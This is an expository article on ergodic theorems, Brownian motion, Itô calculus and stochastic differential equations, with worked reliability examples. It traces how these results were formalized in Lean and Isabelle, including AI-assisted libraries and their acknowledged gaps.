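By von Neumann's mean ergodic theorem, if a function f has a finite mean square, the averages of f, f∘T, f∘T² and so on converge in mean square to the orthogonal projection of f onto the invariant functions, those with g∘T = g. If f is invariant, every average equals f. If f = g − g∘T for some g, most terms in the sum cancel, and the average of the first n terms is (g − g∘Tⁿ)/n, which tends to 0. Sums of these two kinds of function come arbitrarily close to every f. Mathlib's *Von Neumann Mean Ergodic Theorem in a Hilbert Space* covers any linear map on a Hilbert space that does not increase distances.

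Convergence in mean square does not guarantee that any single run converges. For example, suppose an alarm sounds in hour n with probability 1/n, independently of other hours. Its indicator tends to 0 in mean square, but the alarm almost surely sounds infinitely often.

Birkhoff's pointwise theorem applies to single runs. If f is integrable, its averages converge almost surely and in mean to E[f | I], where I is the σ-algebra of invariant events. If T is ergodic, the limit is E[f], which is 20/21 for the machine. Birkhoff published in 1931 and von Neumann in 1932. UCLA's *Pointwise Ergodic Theorems* repeats a rumor that Birkhoff published first only because he edited the journal to which von Neumann had submitted.

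The limit depends on the run if T is not ergodic. Suppose half of a factory's machines have a defect that lowers the repair probability to 0.02, so those machines work two thirds of the time. The expected share of time that a randomly picked machine works is 81%, but no machine in the factory works 81% of the time.

A new machine starts out working, so it is not stationary. Birkhoff's theorem still applies to it because the stationary machine starts out working with positive probability, so anything almost sure for the stationary machine is almost sure for the new one. This argument can fail when the state is a real number, because a given starting value may have probability 0. Unlike convergence to a stationary distribution, Birkhoff's theorem does not require the chain to be aperiodic.

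### Proving Birkhoff's theorem

The usual proof begins with the maximal ergodic lemma. Let Sₖ be the sum of the first k terms of f, f∘T, f∘T², …, with S₀ = 0, and let Mₙ be the largest of S₀, …, Sₙ. The lemma is that the integral of f over the event Mₙ > 0 is at least 0.

1. For k from 1 to n, Sₖ = f + Sₖ₋₁∘T, which is at most f + Mₙ∘T.
2. Where Mₙ > 0, the maximum is one of S₁, …, Sₙ, so Mₙ ≤ f + Mₙ∘T. Therefore f ≥ Mₙ − Mₙ∘T there.
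3. Integrate this over the event Mₙ > 0. Outside the event, Mₙ is 0 and Mₙ∘T is at least 0, so the integral of f is at least E[Mₙ] − E[Mₙ∘T]. This difference is 0 because T preserves P.

Letting n grow gives the same inequality for the event that some Sₖ is positive.

To prove the theorem, let m = E[f | I] and ε > 0, and let D be the event that the upper limit of the averages exceeds m + ε. Deleting the first term does not change the upper limit, so D is invariant. Let g be f − m − ε on D and 0 elsewhere. On D, some average of f exceeds m + ε, so some sum of g is positive, while outside D every sum of g is 0. By the lemma, the integral of f − m − ε over D is at least 0. Since D is in I and m = E[f | I], f and m have the same integral over D, so the integral of f − m − ε over D equals −ε · P(D). Therefore P(D) = 0. The same argument applied to −f gives the corresponding bound for the lower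 limit.

Applying the lemma to |f| − α also gives an explicit bound of E|f|/α on the probability that the averages of |f| ever exceed α. For the stationary machine, the probability that broken hours ever make up more than half of the hours so far is at most (1/21)/0.5, or about 9.5%.

### Ergodic theory in Isabelle and Lean

Gouëzel's *Ergodic Theory* (2015), an Isabelle entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, formalizes the recurrence theorems of Poincaré and Kac, Birkhoff's theorem, and Kingman's theorem, which the section on random matrices below describes. Mathlib's *Measure preserving maps*, in Lean, is partly based on this entry.

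Birkhoff's theorem took longer to reach Mathlib. The project *Birkhoff's ergodic theorem in Lean 4* began at a workshop in July 2023 under Gouëzel's supervision, and Lua Viana Reis had a complete proof by June 2024. In the discussion *Birkhoff Ergodic Theorem* (Reis, 2024), reviewers asked for small separate contributions and more general lemmas. When Oliver Butterley took up the work in May 2025, a year of changes to Mathlib had broken the code, and repairing it took hours. Butterley submitted the main theorem that July. Morrison states in *Bourgain's polynomial ergodic theorem* that Mathlib now has the theorem. That benchmark problem is a harder version, in which the averages use only the points of the run at times such as 0, 1, 4 and 9.

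Reis's first version assumed that f was measurable as well as integrable. In Mathlib, an integrable function only has to be almost surely equal to a measurable one. Replacing f by that measurable function changes the averages only on an event of probability 0, because T preserves P and the averages involve only countably many terms. Butterley could therefore drop the measurability assumption.

The proof above compares real numbers, so it does not work for vectors, such as the lengths of several queues. Kudryashov (2023) asked about this case in *Birkhoff ergodic theorem*, and Gouëzel suggested approximating f by a function with finitely many values, then applying the real-valued theorem to each piece and to the size of the error. In December 2025 Reis proposed a more direct proof. The averages converge for invariant functions and for functions of the form g − g∘T, and sums of these two kinds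 of function approximate every integrable f. The maximal bound then shows that a small change in f rarely has a large effect on any of its averages, so the averages of f converge too.

### The strong law of large numbers

For independent repetitions, the strong law follows from Birkhoff's theorem because the shift is ergodic. The Archive's entry *The Laws of Large Numbers* proves it this way from Gouëzel's work. Mathlib has a separate proof of the version mentioned earlier, which needs only pairwise independence:

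```
theorem strong_law_ae (X : ℕ → Ω → E)      -- Let X 0, X 1, … have values in a
    (hint : Integrable (X 0) μ)            --   Banach space E. If X 0 is integrable,
    (hindep : Pairwise (Function.onFun     --   any two of them are independent,
      (fun x y ↦ IndepFun x y μ) X))
    (hident : ∀ i,                         --   and all have the same distribution,
      IdentDistrib (X i) (X 0) μ μ) :
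    ∀ᵐ ω ∂μ, Tendsto                       --   then almost surely the averages
      (fun n : ℕ ↦ (n : ℝ)⁻¹ • ∑ i ∈ range n, X i ω)
      atTop (𝓝 (∫ x, X 0 x ∂μ))            --   converge to the expectation.
```

Pairwise independence is much weaker than full independence. For example, given a sequence of fair coin tosses, we can record for each finite nonempty set of tosses whether the number of heads is odd. Any two of these records are independent, but the records for toss 1 and toss 2 determine the record for the pair. Mathlib's theorem covers these records listed in any order, even when the sequence is not stationary and Birkhoff's theorem does not apply.

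Mathlib's *The strong law of large numbers* follows a proof by Etemadi. Every variable is a difference of two nonnegative ones, so the proof only needs to treat nonnegative variables. It truncates them by replacing Xᵢ with 0 whenever Xᵢ > i. The truncated variables have finite variances, so Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that the average of the first n differs from its expected value by more than ε. The sum of these bounds over n = c, c², c³ and so on, with c > 1, is finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, almost surely only finitely many of these averages differ by more than ε. Truncation almost surely changes only finitely many terms, so the original averages converge along the same values of n. Between cᵏ and cᵏ⁺¹ the sum can only grow, so the average can change by at most a factor of about c. Taking c arbitrarily close to 1 then gives convergence along all n.

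The documentation bounds the total by a multiple of E[X²]. This bound is true but useless when E[X²] is infinite, which the theorem allows. The argument needs a multiple of E[X], and that bound also holds. The error is only in a comment, so it does not affect the theorem.

### Growth rates of random matrices

Birkhoff's theorem is about sums, but it also applies to products of random numbers, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Suppose a measurement error is multiplied at each step by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The expected error grows by 5% per step, but the average logarithm of the factor is ln(0.9)/2 ≈ −0.053, so the error almost surely tends to 0.

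With two interacting errors a and b, each step multiplies a vector by a matrix, and the logarithm of the product's size is no longer a sum. Let ‖M‖ be the largest factor by which a matrix M stretches any vector. Then ‖MN‖ ≤ ‖M‖ · ‖N‖, so the logarithm u(n, ω) of the size of the product after n steps satisfies

u(n + m, ω) ≤ u(n, ω) + u(m, Tⁿω).

Functions with this property are called subadditive cocycles, and Gouëzel's *Theory Kingman* formalizes them in Isabelle. By Kingman's theorem, u(n, ω)/n converges almost surely if the positive part of u(1, ω) is integrable. PlanetMath's *Kingman's subadditive ergodic theorem* adds that the expectation of the limit, which may be −∞, is the infimum of E[u(n, ω)]/n over all n. A finite calculation can therefore prove stability. If T is ergodic and E[u(n, ω)] is negative for a single n, such as 10, the errors almost surely tend to 0.

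Such a check can be necessary even when every matrix is stable on its own. Suppose controller A changes the errors (a, b) to (0.5a + 2b, 0.5b), while controller B changes them to (0.5a, 2a + 0.5b). Either controller alone eventually drives both errors to 0. Let a fair coin choose the controller at each step, and let both errors start positive. A stretch of j steps with A makes the first error at least 4j · 0.5ʲ times the old second error, and a stretch of j steps with B makes the second error at least 4j · 0.5ʲ times the old first error. Stretches last 2 steps on average, so the average logarithm of these factors is ln 4 + E[ln j] − 2 ln 2 = E[ln j] ≈ 0.51 per stretch, or 0.25 per step. In the long run, the errors almost surely grow at an average rate of at least 28% per step.

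Oseledets's 1965 multiplicative theorem gives the growth rate for each starting vector. *Multiplicative Ergodic Theorems* states it with rates λ₁ > … > λₖ and nested random subspaces, where the smallest subspace containing a vector determines its rate. In the example, both matrices have determinant 0.25, so the two rates add up to ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39, and the second is therefore at most −1.64. In the long run, errors grow unless they start in exactly the right ratio, which depends on all the future coin tosses. Errors that do start in that ratio shrink by at least 80% per step in the long run.

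The *Ergodic_Theory* page for Gouëzel's entry lists no theory named after Oseledets, and Mathlib does not appear to have his theorem either. The entry does contain the main result of Gouëzel and Karlsson's *Subadditive and Multiplicative Ergodic Theorems* (2015), which refines Kingman's theorem. Let T be ergodic and let A be the limit of u(n, ω)/n, assumed finite. Almost surely, there are infinitely many times n at which every initial stretch of l ≤ n steps contributes about A · l to u(n, ω), with an error that is small compared with l when l is large. Gouëzel and Karlsson use this to find the direction in which random compositions of distance-nonincreasing maps move a point. A proof of Oseledets's theorem in Isabelle could build on this result or on Kingman's theorem. *Lyapunov Exponents to Predict the Behavior of the Product of Random Matrices* (Bermúdez Guzmán, 2025) gives a pen-and-paper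 proof of the two-dimensional case from Kingman's theorem.

### Good averages and fatal failures

Like the convergence theorem for Q-learning, the ergodic theorems give no rate. Consider a second machine that breaks down with probability 0.000001 per hour and returns to work with probability 0.00002. It also works 95.2% of the time in the long run, but its working periods last 114 years on average and its repairs almost 6. If it is stationary, it stays in the same state throughout its first year with probability about 98%. Birkhoff's theorem gives the same conclusion for both machines. An engineer who needs a result for the first year has to use the transition probabilities, for example through a finite-time bound.

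Some ergodic averages have bounds with explicit constants. Van Doorn, Durcik and colleagues (2026), in *A Blueprint for the Formalization of Norm-Variation of Multiple Ergodic Averages*, study averages of products, such as the fraction of hours i for which the machine is broken both in hour i and in hour 2i. For products of two factors, they take averages over any increasing sequence of numbers of hours and bound the sum of the mean squares of the changes from one average to the next. This limits how often the averages can change by a given amount. With more factors, they bound a sum of higher powers instead. After the team formalized the main statements by hand, AI models wrote virtually all of the Lean proof within a week. The project's rules require an explicit constant in every inequality, not just a claim that one exists. For two factors between −1 and 1, the square root of the sum is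 at most 2³⁴⁴, which allows about 10²⁰⁹ successive changes with a root mean square of 0.1. The bound does not limit how late those changes can occur.

Even with a fast rate, a long-run average would not guarantee safety, because it counts every broken hour equally. Suppose the first machine is a cooling pump, and the plant is destroyed if the pump stays broken for more than 24 hours. The pump breaks down about 83 times a year, and a repair takes more than 24 hours with probability 0.8²⁴, or 0.47%, so a fatal outage occurs every two and a half years on average. To include the damage, the modeller can add a counter for the hours since the breakdown and a permanent "destroyed" state. The pump then almost surely ends up in that state, and its long-run share of working time falls from 95.2% to 0.

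## Moving to continuous time: Brownian motion, stochastic integrals and stochastic differential equations

The cooling pump changes state only on the hour, but the level of a tank can change at any moment and by any amount. Even a continuous-time Markov chain cannot describe the tank's level, because the chain's state changes only in jumps. Most models of quantities that vary randomly and continuously start from Brownian motion.

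The buffer has a version of this kind. In one tick, its contents change by −0.2 on average, with variance 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The continuous version has the same average and variance per tick:

X_t = 3 − 0.2t + √0.96 · B_t,

where B is a Brownian motion. It reaches 10 before 0 with probability 3.92%, compared with 4.19% for the original buffer. A proof of this number first needs a process B, and constructing one in a proof assistant was a project in itself.

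### Brownian motion at finitely many times

A Brownian motion starts at 0 and almost surely has continuous paths. Its increments over disjoint intervals are independent, and B_t − B_s is normal with mean 0 and variance t − s. For example, B₄ is B₁ plus an independent normal variable with variance 3, so the covariance of B₁ and B₄ is the variance of B₁, which is 1. In general, the covariance of B_s and B_t is the smaller of s and t.

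The definition in *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* requires continuous paths and, for any finite list of times, a jointly normal vector with mean 0 and covariances min(tᵢ, tⱼ). "Jointly normal" means that every weighted sum of the entries is normal. For such vectors, covariance 0 implies independence, so proving independence reduces to a short calculation. This implication can fail if each entry is normal but the vector is not jointly normal. For example, if N is standard normal and a fair coin independent of N decides the sign S, then N and S·N are both normal with covariance 0, but they are dependent because they always have the same absolute value.

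A normal vector with given covariances exists only if no weighted sum of its entries would have a negative variance. To check this, the Lean proof writes the covariance min(tᵢ, tⱼ) as the integral of the product of the indicators of [0, tᵢ] and [0, tⱼ]. The variance of Σ aᵢB_{tᵢ} is then the integral of a square, so it is never negative. Weighted sums of independent standard normal variables can therefore be chosen to have the required covariances.

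Dropping some times from the list leaves a normal vector with the remaining covariances, so these distributions are consistent. The Kolmogorov extension theorem therefore gives a measure on the set of all functions from times to real numbers.

### Why the extension does not give continuous paths

Let U be a uniformly random time between 0 and 1, independent of B, and let B′ equal B except at time U, where B′ is higher by 1. As with the earlier process Z, which is 1 at a single random time and 0 otherwise, the spike does not change the joint distributions at finitely many times. The extension theorem therefore gives B and B′ the same measure, even though B has continuous paths almost surely and B′ almost surely does not.

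A process Y is a modification of X if, at each fixed time, Y and X are almost surely equal. B is a modification of B′. *The Kolmogorov Continuity Theorem* (2020), a post on the stochastic calculus blog Almost Sure, recommends working with a continuous modification when one exists.

### The Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem

The Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem gives a condition for such a modification to exist. Let X be a process on the times from 0 to 1, and suppose that for some p > 0, q > 1 and M,

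E[|X_s − X_t|ᵖ] ≤ M|s − t|^q for all s and t.

Then X has a modification with continuous paths. For every γ below (q − 1)/p, each of its paths changes by at most a constant times |s − t|^γ between times s and t, a property called Hölder continuity.

The condition q > 1 is essential. If X jumps from 0 to 1 at the random time U, then |X_s − X_t|ᵖ has expectation |s − t| for every p. X then satisfies the inequality with q = 1 but has no continuous modification.

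For Brownian motion, the second moment of an increment is |s − t|, which again gives only q = 1. The fourth moment is 3|s − t|², so p = 4 and q = 2 work, and γ can be anything below 1/4. In general, the moment of order p = 2n gives q = n and allows any γ below (n − 1)/(2n), so every γ below 1/2 can be reached with a large enough n.

The usual proof has four steps:

1. Divide the times from 0 to 1 into 2ⁿ equal intervals. By Markov's inequality, X changes by 2^(−γn) or more over a given interval with probability at most M · 2^(−qn) · 2^(γpn).
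2. The probability that this happens for any of the 2ⁿ intervals is at most M · 2^(−(q−1−γp)n). The sum of these bounds over n is finite if γ < (q − 1)/p, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, almost surely all changes are smaller than 2^(−γn) once n is large enough.
3. A chain of these intervals, with at most two of each length, connects any two nearby endpoints. X is therefore Hölder continuous on the set of all endpoints.
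4. Let Y_t be the limit of X at endpoints approaching t. Y has continuous paths. At a fixed t, the moment condition makes the same values of X converge to X_t in probability, so Y_t = X_t almost surely.

The Lean team chose a more general version from a 2023 paper by Krätschmer and Urusov. The index set can be any space that can be covered by at most cε^(−d) balls of radius ε, and the condition becomes q > d. With d = 2, the theorem applies to a random temperature at each point of a factory floor. The proof replaces the endpoints with increasingly fine finite grids. A grid of N points can have about N² pairs of neighbours, and summing a bound over every pair would require q > 2d. A combinatorial lemma reduces the number of pairs to about 2N but allows slightly larger distances between them.

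The theorem is stated for every p > 0, but the published proof covered only p ≥ 1, so the team added the case 0 < p < 1. They also had trouble with measurability when they combined modifications for different values of γ into one process. They needed to know how each modification was constructed, so they strengthened the theorem's statement to include the construction.

### The Lean project and the Isabelle entry

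Degenne and Pfaffelhuber formalized the extension theorem themselves, then planned the rest as an open project. They wrote the plan as a blueprint, a website that divides a proof into small lemmas in ordinary mathematical language and graphs their dependencies. The front page of their *Brownian Motion* splits the work into two parts, where one covers the normal distributions and their extension and the other covers the continuity theorem. Before inviting others to contribute, they wrote the main definitions in Lean so that everyone's code would fit together.

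Volunteers claimed lemmas in an online chat. Automatic checks compiled each contribution, and a person reviewed it. Ledvinka and Marion joined in this way and became co-authors. The project's website, *Formalization of Brownian motion*, credits five more contributors. The work exposed one small gap in the blueprint and several wrong constants. Constants were easier to correct in Lean than in the blueprint, because Lean reports every later calculation that a change breaks.

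The project also made Mathlib more convenient for probability. `HasLaw X μ P` states both that X is measurable and that μ is its distribution, which rules out the case where X is non-measurable and Mathlib gives it distribution 0 by default. By November 2026 Mathlib had multivariate normal distributions and the definition of a pre-Brownian motion, which has the right joint distributions but need not be continuous. The construction of Brownian motion is in the project's own package, BrownianMotion. An auditor should check which definition a claim uses, because B′ is also a pre-Brownian motion, and a bound on the probability that it ever reaches a level could be wrong.

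*The Kolmogorov-Chentsov Theorem* (Pardillo Laursen and Foster, 2025) proves the classical version of the theorem in Isabelle for a single time axis, following a textbook by Klenke. Pardillo Laursen and Foster present it as a step towards Brownian motion. According to the Lean team, the pair's Isabelle code for Brownian motion itself appeared to be unfinished as of December 2025.

The Lean construction also yields the Wiener measure, a probability measure on the space of continuous functions, where "the path reaches 10 before 0" is an event. Another formalized result is that B_t/t almost surely tends to 0. This implies that the continuous buffer almost surely stops, because X_t/t then tends to −0.2, so X eventually becomes negative and must have passed through 0.

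### Why ordinary integration fails

Suppose an operator reduces the noise when the tank is nearly full, so that the size of the noise at time s is H_s instead of √0.96. The accumulated noise should then be the integral of H with respect to B. A Brownian path almost surely has no derivative at any time, so this integral cannot be defined as the ordinary integral of H_s times the derivative of B.

The next idea is to divide the time from 0 to t into n equal pieces of length Δ = t/n, multiply each increment of B by a value of H from the same piece, and add up the products. These sums converge for every continuous H only if the path has finite total variation, meaning that the sum of the sizes of its increments stays bounded as n grows.

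Brownian paths do not have this property. The square of each increment has mean Δ and variance 3Δ² − Δ² = 2Δ². The sum of the n squares therefore has mean t and variance 2t²/n, so it converges in mean square to t, which is the quadratic variation of B. The sum of squares is at most the largest absolute value of an increment times the sum of the absolute values. The largest absolute value tends to 0 because the path is continuous, so if the sum of the absolute values stayed bounded, the sum of squares would tend to 0 instead of t.

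Even for an integrand as simple as H = B, the integral depends on where in each piece H is evaluated. If each increment up to time T is multiplied by the value of B at the start of its piece, the sums converge to (B_T² − T)/2, which has mean 0. With the value at the end, they converge to (B_T² + T)/2, which has mean T. Kiyosi Itô's integral uses the start, so H can depend only on what is known before the increment. A trader who could use the end values would know each price change in advance and would make money on average even if the price were fair.

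### The Itô integral

A simple process holds a bounded random value ξₖ from time tₖ to tₖ₊₁, and ξₖ must be known at time tₖ. Its integral is the finite sum of ξₖ(B_{tₖ₊₁} − B_{tₖ}). The construction of the general integral rests on the Itô isometry:

E[(∫ H dB)²] = E[∫ H_s² ds].

We can prove this for a simple process by expanding the square. In a product of two different terms, every factor except the later increment is known by the time that increment begins, so the increment is independent of the other factors. Since it has mean 0, the product has expectation 0. The square of each term has expectation E[ξₖ²] · (tₖ₊₁ − tₖ), and these expectations add up to the right-hand side.

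Let H be any predictable process for which the right-hand side is finite. There are simple processes Hₙ for which E[∫ (H − Hₙ)² ds] tends to 0. By the isometry, the integrals of the Hₙ get arbitrarily close to each other in mean square, so they converge, and we define the integral of H as their limit. For H = B, the isometry gives a variance of ∫ s ds = T²/2, which is also the variance of (B_T² − T)/2.

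Coelho (2026), in *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion*, formalized this construction in Lean on top of the BrownianMotion package. Coelho, an independent researcher, had searched the Lean, Isabelle and Rocq libraries and found no earlier formal version. In Lean, the integral is a linear map:

```
itoIntegralCLM_T T hBmeas :              -- The Itô integral up to time T maps
  Lp ℝ 2 (trimMeasure_T T hBmeas)        --   square-integrable predictable processes
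    →L[ℝ] Lp ℝ 2 μ                       --   to square-integrable random variables.
```

The hardest part was showing that simple processes approximate every H. If they did not, there would be a nonzero predictable process ψ orthogonal to all of them. The integral of such a ψ over every set (s, t] × A, with A known at time s, would be 0. These sets generate the predictable σ-algebra, so by Dynkin's theorem the integral of ψ over every predictable set would also be 0, which makes ψ equal to 0 almost everywhere, a contradiction.

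Coelho then proves that the integral up to an earlier time t is the conditional expectation of the integral up to T, given what is known at t. By the tower property, the integral is therefore a martingale. Its paths need not be continuous yet, because its value at each time is determined only almost surely. To get continuous paths, Coelho uses Doob's maximal inequality to show that the integrals of a suitable sequence of simple processes almost surely converge uniformly on [0, T], and a uniform limit of continuous paths is continuous.

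### Local martingales

Some useful integrands do not satisfy the finiteness condition, and their integrals may not be martingales. Suppose a gambler bets on a Brownian motion with a stake of 1/(1 − s) at time s. The winnings at time t have variance t/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1, and they almost surely reach 1 euro before time 1. If the gambler stops at that point, this is the earlier doubling strategy carried out within one unit of time. The average winnings rise from 0 at time 0 to 1 euro at time 1, so the winnings are not a martingale.

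If the gambler also has to quit at a debt of n euros, the winnings stay between −n and 1 and are a martingale. A process X is a local martingale if there are stopping times τ₁ ≤ τ₂ ≤ … that almost surely tend to infinity, such that X stopped at each τₙ is a martingale. For the gambler, τₙ is the time when the debt reaches n, or infinity if it never does. Almost surely, the largest debt is finite and so τₙ is infinite for all large n.

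Local martingales are almost as useful as martingales for safety proofs. A bounded local martingale is a martingale, and by Fatou's lemma a nonnegative local martingale whose initial value has finite expectation is a supermartingale. The upper bound from Ville's inequality therefore still holds, although an exact probability may not.

The quadratic variation of a continuous local martingale M is the increasing process ⟨M⟩ that starts at 0 and makes M² − ⟨M⟩ a local martingale. Brownian motion B has quadratic variation t, and the stochastic integral ∫ H_s dB_s has quadratic variation ∫ H_s² ds. By Lévy's characterization, a continuous local martingale that starts at 0 and has quadratic variation t is a Brownian motion. The theorem does not assume that the process has normally distributed increments.

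### Itô's formula

Let X_t = X₀ + ∫ a_s ds + ∫ σ_s dB_s, and let f be a function with a continuous second derivative. Itô's formula is

f(X_t) = f(X₀) + ∫ (f′(X_s)a_s + ½f″(X_s)σ_s²) ds + ∫ f′(X_s)σ_s dB_s,

with all integrals from 0 to t. If f also depends on time, Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Itô formula* adds its time derivative to the first integrand. The term with f″ does not appear in ordinary calculus. It is there because the squared increments of B add up to t instead of vanishing.

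For X = B, Coelho's proof divides the time from 0 to t into n pieces and expands f to second order over each piece. This gives three sums:

- The terms f′(B)·(increment) converge to the Itô integral of f′(B).
- In the terms ½f″(B)·(increment)², one can replace each squared increment with its mean Δ, which leaves an ordinary integral in the limit. The errors have mean 0 given the past, so their total shrinks as it does for the quadratic variation.
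- The remainders are at most a constant times the cube of the increment. The sixth moment of an increment is 15Δ³, so the mean square of their sum is at most a constant times n² · Δ³ = t³/n.

UCLA's *Itô integral from Itô formula* starts from the same expansion, without first defining any integral, and obtains the Itô integral as the limit of the first sum.

The first formal version, from June 2026, required the first three derivatives of f to be bounded. This excluded even f(x) = x², so Coelho had to prove the formula for the integral of B separately. By November, *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (Coelho, 2026) had extended the formula to every f with a continuous second derivative. The proof stops the process when it leaves a bounded interval, on which the derivatives are bounded, and then lets the interval grow.

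### Proving the risk of the continuous buffer

To find a martingale for the continuous buffer, try f(x) = exp(cx). With a = −0.2 and σ² = 0.96, the first integrand in Itô's formula is (−0.2c + 0.48c²) · exp(cX_s), which is 0 for c = 5/12. So exp(5X/12) takes the place of 1.5^X, which is exp(0.405X). It starts at e^(5/4) ≈ 3.490 and is 1 at 0 and e^(25/6) ≈ 64.50 at 10. If h is the probability of reaching 10 first, then

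64.50h + (1 − h) = 3.490, so h ≈ 3.92%.

In Lean, the claim that this probability is below 4% has the following conclusion:

```
P {ω | ∃ t, X t ω = 10 ∧          -- "At some time t the level is 10, and
    ∀ s ≤ t, X s ω ≠ 0}           --   it has not been 0 by then"
  < 4 / 100                       --   has probability below 4%.
```

A formal proof needs these theorems:

1. A Brownian motion exists. The BrownianMotion package proves this.
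2. The first time at which X is 0 or 10 is a stopping time. The paths are continuous and the set {0, 10} is closed, so the earlier argument with rational times is enough.
3. exp(5X/12) is a martingale. This does not require Itô's formula, because X is an explicit function of B. Increments are independent of the past, and exp(λ(B_t − B_s)) has expectation exp(λ²(t − s)/2).
4. Stopping a continuous martingale at a bounded stopping time does not change its average. In January 2026 *Stochastic integrals in Lean* listed optional sampling in continuous time as done for martingales and in progress for submartingales.
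5. The fraction (e^(5/4) − 1)/(e^(25/6) − 1) is below 0.04.

As with the original buffer, the upper bound does not require a proof that the process stops.

The 4% claim is true of the continuous buffer but false of the original one, whose risk is 4.19%. If the buffer holds whole packets, the continuous version is only an approximation, which becomes accurate when the steps are small. If each step is a tenth of an item and the steps come often enough to keep the same average and variance per tick, the discrete risk is also 3.92%. By Donsker's theorem, the whole path of a suitably scaled random walk converges in distribution to Brownian motion, but Coelho's library does not contain this theorem. For now, a formal proof about a discrete system should use the discrete model or separately bound the difference between the two models.

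### Stochastic differential equations

In most models, the drift and the noise depend on the current state. Suppose a tank leaks 10% of its contents per unit of time and the noise is proportional to the level:

dX_t = −0.1X_t dt + 0.2X_t dB_t, with X₀ = 3.

This is shorthand for the equation X_t = 3 − ∫ 0.1X_s ds + ∫ 0.2X_s dB_s. The general form is dX_t = b(X_t) dt + σ(X_t) dB_t, where b and σ are functions. A solution is an adapted process with continuous paths that almost surely satisfies the corresponding integral equation at all times.

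The standard theorem requires b and σ to be Lipschitz, so that for some K,

|b(x) − b(y)| ≤ K|x − y| and |σ(x) − σ(y)| ≤ K|x − y| for all x and y.

If the starting value X₀ has a finite mean square and is known at time 0, as Chaudhary's *Lecture 5 (Remaining part)* assumes, there is exactly one solution, up to an event of probability 0. The tank satisfies the condition with K = 0.2. Almost Sure's *existence of solutions to stochastic differential equations* (2010) gives another example, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which drifts back towards its mean while noise disturbs it.

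Without this condition, a solution can become infinite in finite time or fail to be unique, even if there is no noise. The equation x′ = x² with x(0) = 1 has the solution 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1. The equation x′ = 2√|x| with x(0) = 0 has at least two solutions, 0 and t².

The proof repeatedly substitutes a guess into the equation. For a process X, let Φ(X) be the right-hand side of the integral equation, so that a solution is a fixed point of Φ. For two guesses X and Y, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the difference between the ordinary integrals and the Itô isometry bounds the difference between the stochastic ones. For all t up to T, the result is

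E[|Φ(X)_t − Φ(Y)_t|²] ≤ C ∫ E[|X_s − Y_s|²] ds, with C = 2K²(T + 1) and the integral from 0 to t.

After n applications of Φ, the bound contains the factor (CT)ⁿ/n!, which tends to 0. Some power of Φ is therefore a contraction, so Φ has exactly one fixed point by Banach's fixed-point theorem.

Coelho formalized this argument for every T, but the result is weaker than the standard theorem. The fixed point belongs to a space in which two processes count as equal if they agree at almost every pair of time and outcome. Such a process could have a spike at a random instant, like B′, so whether its level ever reaches 10 is not well defined. The library's *formal-mathfin* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists continuous paths and pathwise uniqueness as unproved. Continuity takes only a few lines to prove on paper. Both integrals in the equation have continuous versions, so substituting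 the fixed point into the right-hand side gives a continuous process that also solves the equation.

### Certificates in continuous time

For a stochastic differential equation, a barrier certificate V has to satisfy a condition on derivatives instead of one on the next tick's average. Reygner's lecture notes define the operator

LV(x) = b(x)V′(x) + ½σ(x)²V″(x),

which is the rate at which V(X) rises on average when X is at x. If V is nonnegative, has a continuous second derivative and satisfies LV ≤ 0 wherever the process can go before it becomes unsafe, then Itô's formula makes V(X), stopped when X becomes unsafe, a supermartingale. Ville's inequality then bounds the risk.

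For the tank, V(x) = (x/10)⁶ gives LV = (−0.6 + 0.6)V = 0. The risk of ever reaching 10 from 3 is therefore at most 0.3⁶, or about 0.073%. If a relief valve gradually opens above 8 and adds a drift of −0.05(x − 8), LV becomes negative there and the same bound holds.

More of the proof is available in Lean for the first tank than for the second. The first tank has an explicit solution, 3 · exp(−0.12t + 0.2B_t), and Coelho proved that processes of this form solve their equations. The second has no such simple formula, so a user would need a continuous solution from the general theorem before applying Itô's formula.

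Girsanov's theorem helps compare models with different drifts. If we fix a horizon T and a number θ, and multiply the probability of each outcome by exp(−θB_T − θ²T/2), then B_t + θt is a Brownian motion up to time T under the new measure. Setting θ to about −0.102 changes the buffer's drift from −0.2 to −0.1, so an engineer can reweight simulated runs instead of producing new ones. In Coelho's version, θ can be any bounded predictable process. The horizon must be finite because, over an infinite run, X_t/t tends to −0.2 under one measure and to −0.1 under the other, so no reweighting can turn one into the other.

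### What is formalized as of late 2026

Mathlib did not have Itô's formula when Monticone (2024) asked about it in *Itô's Lemma*. Less than three years later, Lean has most of a first course in stochastic calculus, although little of it is in Mathlib. Apart from Brownian motion, the results in this table are in Coelho's library.

| Topic | Proved in Lean | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Brownian motion | existence, independence of the future from the past, B_t/t → 0 | reflection principle, no derivative at any time |
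| Itô integral | for Brownian motion, with continuous paths | other driving processes |
| Quadratic variation | convergence in mean square for Brownian motion | ⟨M⟩ for a general continuous local martingale |
| Itô's formula | for continuous adapted a and σ and one Brownian motion | the general two-dimensional formula |
| Lévy's characterization | with "M² − t is a local martingale" as a hypothesis | a version stated through ⟨M⟩ |
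| Girsanov's theorem | for bounded drifts | unbounded drifts under Novikov's condition |
| Lipschitz equations | one mean-square solution up to any T | continuous paths, pathwise uniqueness |

Coelho wrote the library with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. The library grew from about 52,000 to 158,000 lines between its third and fourth published descriptions. It records 804 results, of which 766 have full proofs and 18 restate theorems from Mathlib or BrownianMotion. The remaining 20 prove less than their names suggest. Eleven of those, including the reflection principle, assume the textbook conclusion as a hypothesis. `#print axioms` would not reveal this, but the library labels each case and describes what is missing.

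An earlier version had a less visible problem, which was that one of its main theorems was vacuously true. The theorem was that option prices in a model with n time steps converge to the Black–Scholes price, the standard formula in continuous time. It assumed that the model allows no riskless profit for any n, including n = 0. But when n = 0, the length of a step is T/0, which is 0 in Lean, so the assumption could never hold. Every automatic check passed, and the error was found only when someone read the statement. The corrected version starts at n = 1 and includes a proof that its assumption can hold.

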